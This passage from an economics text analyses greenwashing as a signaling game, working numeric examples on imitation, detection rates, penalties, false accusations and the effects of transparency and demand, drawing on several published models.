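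A budget somewhat above R makes separation possible but reduces the hidden work. Suppose α = 0.5 and the committed firm has 125 to spend; with 200, it would need no distortion. Spread evenly, 125 buys a level of about 63 in everything, and an imitator could copy the visible half for 62.5. To deter the imitator, the firm has to spend 100 on the visible half, which leaves 25 for the rest. Visible effort rises to 80 and hidden effort falls to 40. Customers now know for certain that the firm cares, but the hens in transit are worse off than they would be if the firm had spread its budget evenly.

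A larger budget can therefore reduce the good the industry does. With φ = 0.8, the committed firm prefers to pool if its budget is below about 120 and to separate if it is above. At a budget of 115, 80 committed firms spread their money evenly and 20 imitators copy the visible half, for a total of about 5,460 units of effort. At 125, the committed firms shift money to the visible half and the imitators drop out. The total falls to 4,800, about 12% less, even though each committed firm has 10 more to spend.

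### When better information makes things worse

The same loss can occur without any budget limit. The title of Wu and colleagues' *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* refers to the real work that imitators do. Under pooling, customers can't tell imitators from responsible firms, but the imitators add to total spending on responsible conduct. When separation replaces pooling, customers can tell the firms apart, but the imitators' spending is lost.

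With φ = 0.8, raising transparency from 0.15 to 0.16 moves 100 firms from one outcome to the other. The 20 imitators stop making an effort, and the 80 committed firms raise their visible effort from 80 to about 141.

| | α = 0.15, pooling | α = 0.16, separation |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 6,640 | 7,186 |
| Total cost | 16,600 | 21,440 |

Total effort rises in this example, but the added effort costs more per unit. The imitators stopped at a moderate level, so their effort cost an average of 2.5 per unit. The committed firms now concentrate theirs in a few activities, where each additional unit costs almost 9. The overspending is a net loss to society if a unit is worth less than that, counting the firm's own satisfaction, and a net gain if it is worth more. Wu and colleagues show that welfare can fall at this point, but the example suggests that it need not.

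Past that point, the overspending shrinks as transparency rises, with the visible level falling from 141 at α = 0.16 back to 80 at α = 0.5. Total effort also falls, reaching 6,400 units at α = 0.5, because firms have less need to show customers that they are responsible. A campaigner who counted only total effort could mistake this decline for a loss of concern among firms.

Customers can also cause the switch by bargaining harder. In another version of the model, they keep part of the value they place on responsibility, which leaves the firm with a smaller premium and attracts fewer imitators. At α = 0.25, cutting the premium from 100 to 50 would end overspending, because copying the undistorted level already costs 50. Where firms had been pooling, however, a smaller premium can cause them to separate and reduce welfare in the way just described. Customers always gain from their bargaining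 power, so they would have no reason not to use it.

### Customers who care about conduct

In Wu and colleagues' model, customers pay for a firm's motive, but many real customers would say they care only about what happens to the hens. Wu and colleagues therefore add a payment for each unit of effort, whichever firm supplies it. Customers can pay directly for visible effort, but they have to guess how much hidden effort a firm makes. Their guess depends on whether they think the firm is committed, since only a committed firm makes any hidden effort.

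This makes a reputation for good motives valuable even when customers don't care about motives. Suppose they pay 1 per unit of effort. At α = 0.5, a firm they believe to be committed earns an extra 40 for hidden effort, which gives a profit-only firm a reason to imitate it. All three regimes still occur when this is the only reward. Transparency then deters imitation both by giving an imitator more to copy and by leaving less hidden effort to take credit for.

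If customers pay for both motive and effort, the committed firm may have to distort its spending over a wider range of α. With the original reward of 100 for motive and 1 per unit of effort, overspending ends at α = 0.64 instead of 0.5, because customers now cover part of the imitator's costs and offer it a bigger prize. Both types also favour visible work even when customers know which type they face. The profit-only firm supplies 16 units of it for the money, and the committed firm supplies 96 while keeping its hidden effort at 80. Some neglect of hidden activities would therefore continue even if no customers were fooled.

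### Advertising and rivals

*Greenwashing Under Competition*, published in the journal Manufacturing and Service Operations Management, adds advertising and competition to a model with the same two types of firm. It distinguishes action-based greenwashing, in which a profit-only firm invests in visible activities, from message-based greenwashing, in which it advertises itself as responsible. The imitators discussed so far in this section all use the action-based kind. Customers in the newer model draw conclusions from both activities and advertising.

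The same three regimes appear, depending on how strongly advertising influences customers. When its influence is high, the profit-only firm greenwashes. When it is moderate, the responsible firm overinvests to deter imitation, and when it is low, the two types separate naturally. Influential advertising plausibly acts like a larger R in the no-imitation condition, since it raises what a firm can gain by passing for a responsible one.

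Competition matters most when customers can see little of what firms do. The profit-only firm then strongly prefers to greenwash, and it gets away with this if competition is weak. If competition is intense, the responsible firm overinvests to stop it. Wu and colleagues' model offers a likely reason. In the model, a responsible firm tolerates imitators when proof costs more than the reward it loses by pooling with them. A firm with close rivals probably loses more by pooling, because customers who can't tell it from an imitator may buy from the imitator. At α = 0.1 and φ = 0.8, proof cost 31 and pooling cost 20. If rivalry raised the cost of pooling to 40, the responsible firm would prove itself.

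*Greenwashing Under Competition* also reports that when transparency is high, stronger advertising influence can increase both responsible activity and social welfare, although greenwashing leaves customers worse off. That fits the earlier finding that the threat of imitation makes committed firms do more. It offers little reassurance when customers can see almost none of a firm's work. An advertisement about hidden work can cost the same whether or not anyone has done the work, so a committed firm cannot make the advertisement more expensive to imitate by doing more. The imitator pays only for the advertisement unless someone is likely to expose false claims.

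## What detection rate and penalty make faking unprofitable?

Suppose inspectors check claims in the reference game and expose a cosmetic measure with probability d, the detection rate. A firm they expose loses the whole reward R and suffers a further penalty F, which might be a fine, a boycott or the departure of its best staff. It also doesn't recover the k it spent on the cosmetic measure.

If observers believe every claim that survives inspection, a profit-only firm that fakes can expect

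(1 − d)R − dF − k = (R − k) − d(R + F).

It would get 0 by doing nothing, so faking doesn't pay when

d ≥ (R − k)/(R + F).

The numerator is what a successful fake earns, which is 80 with the usual numbers. The denominator is what the firm loses if inspectors catch the fake.

| Penalty (F) | Loss on exposure (R + F) | Detection rate that deters faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.4 |
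| 300 | 400 | 0.2 |
| 700 | 800 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, inspectors have to catch four fakes in five, because a firm that is caught loses only the reward. With a penalty of 700, they need to catch only one in ten. Raising the cost of faking, k, also lowers the required detection rate. At a penalty of 100, raising k from 20 to 60 halves the rate from 0.4 to 0.2.

Detection also removes the equilibrium in which observers believe no claims. Once d is above the cutoff, only a committed firm could gain from an unexpected claim, so under the intuitive criterion observers should believe the first firm to make one.

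### Detection below the cutoff

Weaker checks reduce imitation but don't end it. The next table assumes that the penalty is 100, that 30 of every 100 firms are committed, and that inspectors never accuse an honest firm.

| Detection rate (d) | Imitators among the 70 profit-only firms | Reward for an unexposed claim | Committed firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 33 | 18 |
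| 0.2 | 38 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 71 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 85 |

At a detection rate of 0.2, about 38 firms imitate and inspectors expose about 8 of them. That leaves 30 fakes alongside 30 real claims, so each surviving claim earns 50. An imitator has an 80% chance of earning that 50, so its expected revenue is 40, which just covers the 20 it spends and the 20 it expects to lose in penalties. The first few inspections change little because they mostly remove the profit of 10 that each imitator was making.

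Detection and penalties can do much more for firms that care somewhat than for firms that care only about profit. With a v of 95, committed firms gave up real investment earlier because it cost them 5 more than a fake. A detection rate of 0.04 and a penalty of 100 close that gap. The 30 committed firms can then go back to rebuilding their barns, but all 70 profit-only firms still imitate, so an inspector who counted only the fakes would think the programme had failed.

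### When real investment pays for everyone

So far, a profit-only firm that stopped faking did nothing instead, because real investment cost 120 and earned at most 100. Now suppose that real investment costs only 60 and that a committed firm recovers 45 of it. The committed firm still pays a net 15. But a profit-only firm could now earn 100 − 60 = 40 honestly, so a fake has to beat 40 instead of 0. It fails to do so when

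d ≥ (C − k)/(R + F).

With these costs, the required detection rate falls by half at every penalty, to 0.4 with no penalty, 0.2 with a penalty of 100, and 0.05 with a penalty of 700.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive both cutoffs from one rule. They study institutions, such as lenders, whose applicants can either improve or fake an improvement. In the symbols used here, the numerator is the smaller of C and R, minus k. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an applicant who is caught lying loses that and pays a penalty of 1. The applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or misreport assets for 0.2. If the lender catches 5% of false reports, misreporting costs 0.3 on average, including the expected loss from being caught, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, misreporting costs 1, and the same applicant earns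 the credential.

When real investment is profitable for every firm, checking makes all 100 invest, so observers can't tell which ones care. For anyone who mainly wants hens out of cages, this pooling equilibrium is probably better than the outcome under the original costs, where perfect deterrence left 30 firms investing and 70 doing nothing.

The profit-only firms gain too. Without checks, they would all fake, each claim would earn 30, and each imitator would net 10. With checks, they would invest and net 40, and the committed firms would net 85 instead of 15. Every firm in such an industry would be better off with inspections, provided they were cheap enough. With the original costs, the imitators would lose their 10 and have good reason to lobby against inspection.

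Observers who reward firms for their motives would undo some of this. If all 100 firms invested, those observers would pay each firm only 30, less than the 60 that a profit-only firm spends. Profit-only firms would stop investing until only 20 of them remained alongside the 30 committed firms, which would raise the reward to 60 but leave half the barns as they were.

The cutoff also assumes that observers already trust claims. In a distrustful industry a claim earns less, so a firm caught faking loses less. With a penalty of 100, a detection rate of 0.2 is enough to prevent faking in an industry that is already honest, but ruling out an outcome in which faking persists takes a rate of 0.25. In general, the higher rate is (C − k)/(C + F).

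### False alarms

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse a real investor with probability e, the false-alarm rate, and observers believe them, a committed firm expects R + v − C − e(R + F). It stays in the market only if

e ≤ (R + v − C)/(R + F).

With the original costs, the limit is 0.85 without a penalty, 0.43 with a penalty of 100 and 0.11 with a penalty of 700. Inspectors must therefore be more careful when a heavy penalty is used to make up for weak detection.

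If inspectors catch half of all fakes and wrongly accuse a fifth of honest firms, the penalty must be at least 60 to deter faking and at most 325 to keep the committed firm in. For a less committed firm, with a v of 60 instead of 105, the upper limit is 100. A penalty of 200 would therefore keep out both fakes and moderately committed firms. Observers would see a small, entirely honest industry and might well think the penalty was working.

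Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this an over-penalization trap. In their model, more auditing catches more fakes but also produces more false accusations. Accuracy is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter faking. Beyond that level, no one fakes, so extra audits can harm only honest applicants.

Suppose the chance of falsely accusing an honest firm is one-fifth of the chance of detecting a faker (e = d/5). An honest firm then expects to lose 16 in every row of the first table, where each row deters faking equally. With no penalty, this is a 16% chance of losing 100. With a penalty of 700, it is a 2% chance of losing 800, which could close a small firm. If the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the loss it imposes, society should prefer more detection and lighter penalties. An institution that doesn't bear that harm would prefer less detection and heavier penalties,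 because detection costs it money and severity doesn't. Under one assumption about how the harm grows, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting it is to fake, and that greater temptation calls for more inspections instead.

### Firms that stop talking

Even accurate audits can discourage firms from reporting good results. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model a firm with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The firm can't lie, but it can announce a success and keep quiet about a failure, which they define as greenwash. An activist may audit a firm that announces only a success and punishes it if it has hidden a failure, but nobody punishes a firm for saying nothing.

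No firm greenwashes if the expected penalty, dF (the detection rate times the penalty), is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. A firm with one success and one failure then has to disclose both or neither, and its choice depends on what investors already thought of it.

Suppose a success is worth 100 and a failure 0, and a firm has an even chance of knowing how each of its two activities turned out. If it discloses one success and one failure, it is worth 100. A firm whose activities succeed 80% of the time is worth about 127 if it stays silent, because investors assume that it probably did well and hasn't heard yet. A firm whose activities succeed half the time is worth only 73 if silent, so it discloses both results. The threat of punishment therefore gets more information out of the firm with the worse record.

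Lyon and Maxwell point out that activists gave BP a greenwash award at the 2002 Earth Summit, while Exxon, a loud sceptic about climate change, attracted less of their attention. The same pattern appears in *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, a study of accusations by campaigning organisations, where firms accused of environmental greenwashing later disclosed less environmental information. But those accused over climate claims also cut their emissions, so less disclosure doesn't necessarily mean less real work. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that firms should have better internal systems for measuring their impact, because investors would then be less likely to mistake their silence for ignorance.

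### Accusations that nobody should believe

False alarms create a problem for the first cutoff. Suppose detection is good enough to stop every profit-only firm from faking. Observers then know that only committed firms make claims, so if inspectors accuse one, observers should conclude that the inspectors made a mistake and keep paying the firm 100. But then a profit-only firm that faked and got caught would also keep the reward, so it would no longer have enough reason not to fake.

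This can't happen if inspectors never make mistakes, because an accusation then proves that the claim was false whatever observers expected. With even a small false-alarm rate, full separation needs a penalty that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as a fine or the automatic loss of a licence. The faker risks only that penalty, so the cutoff becomes

d ≥ (R − k)/F.

| Penalty fixed by rule (F) | Cutoff if observers withdraw the reward | Cutoff if they don't |
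|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | None is high enough |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The difference is large when penalties are light and nearly disappears when they are heavy. If inspectors sometimes accuse an honest firm, a certification scheme that relies entirely on customers' anger can't achieve full separation when customers are fully rational, however good the inspectors are.

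If the penalty is too small to deter faking by itself, some firms will still fake, because if none did, every accusation would be a false alarm and observers would ignore it. With a penalty of 100, a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, three or four of the 70 profit-only firms fake. Inspectors expose about half of these fakes and wrongly accuse one or two of the 30 committed firms. An accused firm is therefore almost as likely to be committed as fake, so observers still give it about 46, compared with 94 for a firm that nobody has accused. That difference and the penalty together are just enough to deter the other profit-only firms from faking. With no penalty, about 13 firms would fake even if inspectors caught nine fakes in ten.

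A similar problem arises in criminal trials. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, studied jurors who consider both imperfect evidence and how common crime is. When crime is very rare, a defendant is more likely to be innocent, so these jurors are reluctant to convict. Friedman and Wickelgren found that no punishment, however severe, can push crime below a certain rate, although better evidence can lower that rate. The penalty is imposed only if a jury agrees, so it works like the reward in the reference game rather than like an automatic fine.

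The same difficulty arises in Spence's job market model. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Importance of Grades* explains that employers in earlier signaling models ignored students' grades. If education has already separated good applicants from poor ones, a bad grade can only be bad luck. Daley and Green's *Market signaling with grades* showed that separating equilibria fail standard tests of plausibility when grades are informative enough relative to the differences in signaling costs. Good applicants can then rely partly on their grades and spend less on the signal.

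Real observers may not reason like this. Shoppers who believe every accusation, without considering how rare faking has become, will withdraw the reward from any accused firm, so the original cutoff applies. They deter faking more effectively than rational shoppers would, but honest firms lose the reward when inspectors wrongly accuse them.

Observers also have less reason to pay for checks once faking is rare. Suppose a retailer would lose 100 by accepting a false claim and can check a claim for 5. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one claim in 20 is false. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which the receiver sometimes checks and the sender sometimes fakes. A regulator or campaigner who checks regardless of the expected gain avoids this problem.

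A check keeps its value if it can reveal something the firm didn't know. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, consider an agent who knows only roughly how good a product is and may pay for a test. The result would tell buyers more even if they could infer everything the agent knew. An audit of a long supply chain may work this way, because a grocer may not know what happens in every barn. In a related signaling model, they find that better outside information makes costly falsification less attractive, because the sender expects it to correct more of any false impression. They also find that fewer agents take a voluntary test when it is more informative, so a scheme that relies on volunteers may lose firms as its tests improve.

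### Limits on the penalty

Combining very few inspections with an enormous penalty would save money, but penalties are limited in several ways. One is limited liability, which means that a company can't lose more than it has. If a firm has nothing to lose except the reward, inspectors need to catch 80% of its fakes to deter it, even if the legal fine is 700. An established firm that would actually lose 700 is deterred at 10%. If the same detection rate applies to every firm, raising it therefore deters the firms with the most to lose first. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when inspections are costly, it can be best to tolerate some faking by firms with less to lose, so the remaining fakes don't prove that a scheme is badly run.

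Weak enforcement has the same effect as a lower penalty. If the authorities collect a fine of 700 from only one exposed firm in four, the expected penalty is 175, and the cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.29. A fixed maximum penalty also deters less as the reward grows. With a penalty of 700, the cutoff is 0.1 for a reward of 100, 0.2 for 200 and 0.58 for 1,000.

The first cutoff assumes that exposure cancels the reward, but customers rarely get refunds for eggs they bought last year. If exposure comes after the firm has collected the reward, only F can deter faking, and the cutoff is again (R − k)/F. In the Nurofen case described earlier, the fine was less than a seventh of what the company made. If those were the only gains and losses, the claims would have been profitable even if detection had been certain.

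F is hard to estimate in practice, but some evidence suggests that markets alone supply little of it. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) reports that Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental rules, almost all of their loss in market value reflected legal penalties rather than reputational damage. Breaking a pollution rule differs from making a false claim, however. For greenwashing itself, Ongena, Akyildirim and colleagues (2024) report in *Greenwashing* an average abnormal stock return of −0.63%, meaning that share prices fell by that much compared with what investors would otherwise have expected.

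If that fall is the whole loss from exposure and inspectors catch one fake in ten, a firm's expected loss from faking is 0.063% of its market value. Faking would be profitable if a green image added even slightly more than that, after costs. The true loss could be larger, because investors may have already marked down the shares of some firms they suspected before the exposure.

The detection rate, d, also differs between firms. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that campaigning organisations mainly accuse large, visible companies that sell to consumers or produce oil and gas. They focus on advertisements, labels and packaging, and share prices fall when they accuse a company. A small supplier that makes the same claim to another business probably faces a much lower d.

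### Penalties over time

The reference game ends after one claim, whereas a company can exaggerate for years and adjust as its reputation changes. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models this dynamically. Each firm has an environmental value that investors can't see and a public score from a rating agency. Green investment raises the value, while communication raises the score directly, whether or not real work backs it up.

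The rating agency continuously corrects an inflated score towards its true value at a rate a. Controversies also break out λ times a year on average, and each reveals an average share b of the gap between the score and the true value. Investors accept a lower return from firms with high scores, which makes it cheaper for those firms to raise money. The penalty is the higher return investors demand from firms whose past controversies revealed a gap.

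Cartellier and colleagues say that a firm greenwashes when its score is already at or above its true value and it still puts more effort into communication than into green investment. A firm does this at some point if

cost of green investment / cost of communication > (a + bλ)/δ,

where both costs are per unit of effort and δ is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. Communication raises the score at once, but the effect fades at the rate a + bλ. Green investment lasts, but shows up in the score only at that same rate. An impatient firm with a slow rating agency therefore prefers to talk.

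For example, let a = 0.2, b = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The right-hand side is then 4, so the firm greenwashes if green investment costs more than four times as much as communication. If controversies became twice as frequent, the firm would greenwash only if green investment cost more than six times as much. In Cartellier and colleagues' calibration, greenwashing stops when the cost ratio falls to 5.7.

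The investors' penalty doesn't appear in this condition. A harsher penalty makes firms exaggerate less and invest more, but it never eliminates exaggeration, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap that a controversy reveals. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a very small exaggeration carries almost no penalty. In the reference game, by contrast, every exposed fake carries the same penalty F, so a large enough F can end faking. Investors who wanted to stop small exaggerations would probably need a minimum penalty for any revealed gap.

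Detection and punishment reinforce each other only when detection triggers the punishment. In the simulations, more frequent or more revealing controversies make the investors' penalty more effective, because investors punish only what a controversy reveals. A better rating agency reduces greenwashing considerably when there is no penalty, but adds little once the penalty is substantial. But after a controversy removes part of a firm's inflated score, the firm works harder at greenwashing to win it back.

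Cartellier and colleagues tested the model on monthly scores for 3,769 companies from December 2015 to December 2022 (145,508 observations). Covalence, a Swiss company, compiled the scores from published news. The researchers estimated each firm's communication as the part of its environmental reputation that controversies did not explain. Average communication across firms was positive 98.8% of the time. As the model predicts, firms communicated less after their environmental scores rose and more after they fell. A one-point rise in the score went with a fall of about 0.12 points in the monthly flow of communication.

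That pattern fits firms that manage their image, but it doesn't show that the image was false, because Cartellier and colleagues had no good measure of real green investment. Firms with real progress to report would also communicate positively in most months. All the scores came from news coverage, so the way Covalence built them may explain part of the relationship between them. The test also didn't measure how severely investors punished exposed firms, so the prediction that harsher penalties reduce greenwashing without ending it still rests on the model.

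## Can more information or more demand for responsibility backfire?

Campaigners who want more real investment usually ask for better information about what firms do, or try to get more customers to care about responsibility. In the reference game, these correspond to a higher detection rate, d, and a larger reward, R. Better detection makes faking less profitable, but a larger reward attracts imitators as well as honest firms. In several models, one of these changes can, under some conditions, have no effect or reduce the investment it was meant to encourage.

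### When expectations decide

*Building a reputation as a socially responsible firm* (Calveras and Ganuza, 2014) models a firm that chooses between a clean technology and a cheaper dirty one. Customers can't see the choice directly, so they rely on a public signal based on news reports, campaigners and advertising. The signal exposes a dirty firm with probability d and never misidentifies a clean firm as dirty. Lying costs the firm nothing, and an exposed firm loses only the reward, so k and F are both zero.

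The clean technology costs some firms nothing, so they always invest. An equal number could never afford it. The rest, a share θ, are swing firms, which invest only if the reward justifies the cost C. Suppose θ = 0.5, d = 0.5 and R = 100. Of every 100 firms, 25 always invest, 25 never do, and 50 are swing firms.

If customers expect the swing firms to invest, they expect 75 clean firms and 25 dirty ones, about 12 of which escape exposure. A firm with a clean record is then 86% likely to be clean, so it earns 86. A firm that doesn't invest has an even chance of keeping a clean record, so it expects to earn 43. Investing therefore adds 43, so a swing firm will invest if doing so costs no more than that.

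If customers expect the swing firms not to invest, they expect only 25 clean firms, and about 37 dirty ones escape exposure. A clean record now earns 40, a dirty firm expects 20, and investing adds only 20. In general, the highest cost at which investing pays is

R(1 + θ)d / (2 − (1 − θ)d) under optimistic expectations, and

R(1 − θ)d / (2 − (1 + θ)d) under pessimistic ones.

A swing firm whose cost lies between 20 and 43 will do whatever customers expect. If the cost is 30, the industry could settle with either 75 or 25 firms investing, even with the same firms, customers and inspectors, and customers' expectations would be correct in both cases.

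| Detection rate (d) | Highest cost, optimistic customers | Highest cost, pessimistic customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 64 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 87 | 69 | 18 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Better detection raises both limits, so it never makes investing less attractive in this model, but it may not increase investment right away. At a cost of 30, swing firms never invest if d is below 0.36 and always invest if it is above 0.63. Between those rates, swing firms in a pessimistic industry continue not to invest. An inspector who raised d from 0.4 to 0.6 might therefore see no new investment and give up just before the policy began to work.

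Firms stuck in the pessimistic outcome also have reason to resist better detection. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts a swing firm's expected profit from 20 to 18, because the public signal exposes it more often. At d = 0.65, the firm would invest and net about 60.

### More detailed reports

*Multiple Signals in a Corporate Socially Responsible Equilibrium* (Navelski and Munoz-Garcia, 2022) extends the model to reports with more than two possible results, such as a news story describing how much a firm spent and which technology it bought. A clean firm always gets the best report, while a dirty firm may get any of them. Only the chance that a dirty firm gets the best report matters, because any other report reveals that the firm is dirty.

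If a dirty firm is equally likely to get any of N possible reports, the detection rate is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two reports, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Extra detail therefore helps in the same way as better detection. But this assumes that dirty firms get their reports at random. A firm that writes its own sustainability report can fill in ten headings as favourably as two, so customers would be no more likely to catch it.

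Navelski and Munoz-Garcia conclude that richer or more reliable signals first increase a firm's incentive to invest and then reduce it. Their corollaries suggest a different reading. The gain from investing rises with the signal's reliability under both optimistic and pessimistic expectations, and only the gap between the two gains rises and then falls. With θ = 0.5, the gap is widest at a detection rate of about 0.70, and it never peaks at a detection rate below two-thirds.

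They call the number of reports that maximizes this gap optimal. In this example that number is three, but three reports would make the outcome depend as much as possible on what customers happen to expect. With ten reports, a swing firm would invest at any cost up to 69 even if customers expected the worst.

### Firms that blur the evidence

Firms can also make the public signal less accurate, for instance by lobbying the media or flooding it with good news. Calveras and Ganuza assume a dirty firm can do this secretly and at no cost. If it can cut the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the optimistic limit falls from 43 to 24, so a swing firm with a cost of 30 no longer invests.

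Having this option may make the firm worse off. Without it, the firm could have invested and netted 56 in the optimistic outcome. Because the firm has the option, customers expect it to stay dirty and hide the evidence, and it ends up with about 23. The firm would gain by giving up the option in advance. Calveras and Ganuza suggest this as one reason for partnerships such as Starbucks's with the environmental group Conservation International.

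If such a partnership is free, every firm enters one, because customers would assume that a firm that refused never invests. Customers then learn nothing about an individual firm from its membership, but the partnership keeps the public signal accurate enough for swing firms to invest. Customers could learn more if firms had to pay to join. At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm that never invests could expect 50 from joining, while a swing firm that invested would net 70 before paying for the partnership. A price between 50 and 70 would therefore attract only firms that invest.

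Calveras and Ganuza also find that transparency rules and voluntary commitments of this kind are substitutes, so stricter rules can give firms less reason to make them. The published version, *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility*, adds competition between responsible firms. More transparent markets support more responsible firms, but when competition is fiercer, more transparency is needed to sustain the same number of them.

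### Does outside information support a signal or replace it?

The firms in these models rely on the public signal to inform others about them. A firm might also send its own signal, such as a high price. Outside information could then make that signal more credible, or make it unnecessary.

*Watching the Watchers* (Mahenc and Volle, 2019) finds that it adds credibility. In the paper's model, a responsible product costs more to make, and the firm tries to prove its quality through its price. Suppose the extra cost is 100 per unit, and customers value responsibility at anything from 0 to 300, spread evenly. If customers could tell whether the product was responsible, the firm would charge a premium of 200 and sell to a third of them.

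An imitator doesn't pay the extra 100, so it profits from any sale at a premium. To deter it, the responsible firm has to set a price at which an imitator would sell nothing. Without an auditor, that price is 300, and the responsible firm sells nothing at that price either.

Now suppose an independent auditor learns the truth with probability d. When an imitator charges the responsible firm's price, customers value its product at only 1 − d times the real one. At d = 0.1, nobody would pay more than 270 for the imitation, but the keenest tenth of customers would still pay 270 for the real product.

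| Detection rate (d) | Premium that deters imitation | Share of customers who buy | Profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 10% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 20% | 28 |
| 1/3 | 200 | 33% | 33 |

An auditor who misses two fakes in three is still accurate enough for the responsible firm to charge the price it would have chosen anyway. But if the auditor is weak and the responsible firm thinks its rival is likely to cheat, it may do better not to signal at all. A later version, *Price Signaling and Quality Monitoring in Markets for Credence Goods* (Mahenc and Volle, 2021), discusses Volkswagen. Car makers have enough control over their prices to use them as signals, but emissions tests commissioned by an independent non-profit organisation, not prices, revealed that Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars were dirty.

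Daley and Green reach nearly the opposite result for education and grades. To see why, we can return to Spence's job market and add a test that high types pass 90% of the time and low types 10% of the time. Without the test, a high type needs one unit of education to stand out and nets 1.5. With the test, if nobody studies, an employer pays 1.9 to those who pass and 1.1 to those who fail, so a high type can expect 1.82 without any education.

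The test also undermines separation, the outcome in which high types study. Suppose an applicant gets slightly less education than the standard, which makes the employer slightly unsure of their type. That doubt costs a high type little, because they will probably pass the test and dispel it. It costs a low type about eight times as much, because they will probably fail and reinforce it. Education, however, costs a low type only twice as much. A high type would therefore accept more doubt than a low type in return for the same cut in studying, so the employer should infer that an applicant who cuts back is a high type. Others then cut back too, and separation breaks down. If high types passed 60% of the time and low types 40%, the doubt would cost a low type only 1.2 times as much, and separation would survive.

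Daley and Green predict that full pooling replaces it when the prior probability of a high type is high enough, and partial pooling otherwise. Kellogg Insight illustrates the effect of a good reputation with car warranties. Reviewers rated recent Hyundai and Honda cars about equally reliable, but Hyundai offered a better warranty because Honda's reputation already gave buyers some assurance.

The two models differ in how people combine outside information with what they already believe. Daley and Green's employers first form a belief from education and then update it with the grade. If education has fully convinced them, a bad grade changes nothing, so the risk of one can't deter a low type from studying. Mahenc and Volle's customers give the auditor's finding a fixed weight, d, so an imitator loses value even when its price has fully convinced them.

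Mahenc and Volle justify this by treating the price and the audit as independent sources. It seems most reasonable when an audit can produce proof, such as an exhaust pipe reading, since proof should change anyone's mind. A noisy score is more like a grade, so it has the earlier problem with false alarms. Observers who are sure that only honest firms make claims will blame a bad score on error. A regulator who wants firms' own signals to keep working therefore has reason to prefer audits that occasionally prove a claim false over scores that are always somewhat informative.

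Losing separation isn't always bad. *Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) studies firms that raise money by selling claims on their future cash flow. Without ratings, a good issuer proves its quality by keeping part of the cash flow, which is costly because it needs the money now. Informative ratings let it keep less, but investors end up knowing less overall, because they could previously infer its quality fully from how much it kept. Daley, Green and Vanasco knew of no test of this prediction. In their model, keeping cash flow had no benefit beyond signaling, so keeping less reduced waste. If the signal were a cage-free barn, which also benefits hens, the hens would be worse off if firms built fewer of them.

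Information about effort can have the opposite effect from information about type. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu, Pai and colleagues, 2025) models schools that decide how much of a student's effort employers can see. A monopoly school reveals little and collects the gains as fees, while competing schools reveal more to attract able students, who then put in more wasteful effort. If certifiers of responsible conduct competed like this, the extra effort might be worth having.

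### When demand grows faster than honesty

In Calveras and Ganuza's model, both cost limits rise in proportion to R, so more demand always helps. *Talk or Walk the Talk?* (Chen, 2023) shows how more demand can do harm. In Chen's model, some firms can make a green investment at a loss, and others have a profitable but polluting project. Investors pay more for firms they believe are green and less for those they believe pollute. A polluting firm can admit that it pollutes or pay a fixed cost to claim that it is green.

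Suppose investors add R to the value of a firm they know is green and subtract R from one they know pollutes. Lying costs a firm 60. Of every 100 firms, 30 can make a green investment at a net cost of 15, and the other 70 pollute.

| Strength of demand (R) | Polluters claiming to be green | Reward for a green claim if all 30 invest | Does green investment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
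| 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | No |

When demand is at most 30, a polluter would gain no more than 60 by lying, which doesn't exceed the cost of lying, so investors can trust every claim. Above 30, some polluters lie. At 40, three in four claims come from green firms, so a claim earns 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 20. Once demand passes 45, green investment is no longer profitable.

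In the reference game's hybrid equilibrium, stronger demand also attracted imitators, but the reward for a claim stayed fixed at k. In Chen's model the reward falls because polluters that tell the truth lose more as R rises. They lose 40 when R is 40 and 50 when R is 50. More polluters therefore lie, until the reward for a claim has fallen by as much as the payoff from telling the truth.

Whether demand can make green investment pay depends on the cost of lying. In this example, if lying costs less than 30, no level of demand makes green investment pay. If it costs more than 115, green investment pays at every level of demand from 15 to 100. Above 100, some polluters would abandon their projects. Chen concludes that for outcomes that are hard to measure, such as diversity, better disclosure rules matter more than additional investors who care.

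Reliable information about one thing can make lying about another more attractive. Chen considers accurate earnings reports in a market where green projects usually lose money. If green projects lose money 80% of the time and polluting projects 20% of the time, a reported loss raises the chance that a firm is green from 30% to 63%. A polluter that reports a loss is therefore more believable when it claims to be green than one that reports a profit, and it has more to gain from the claim.

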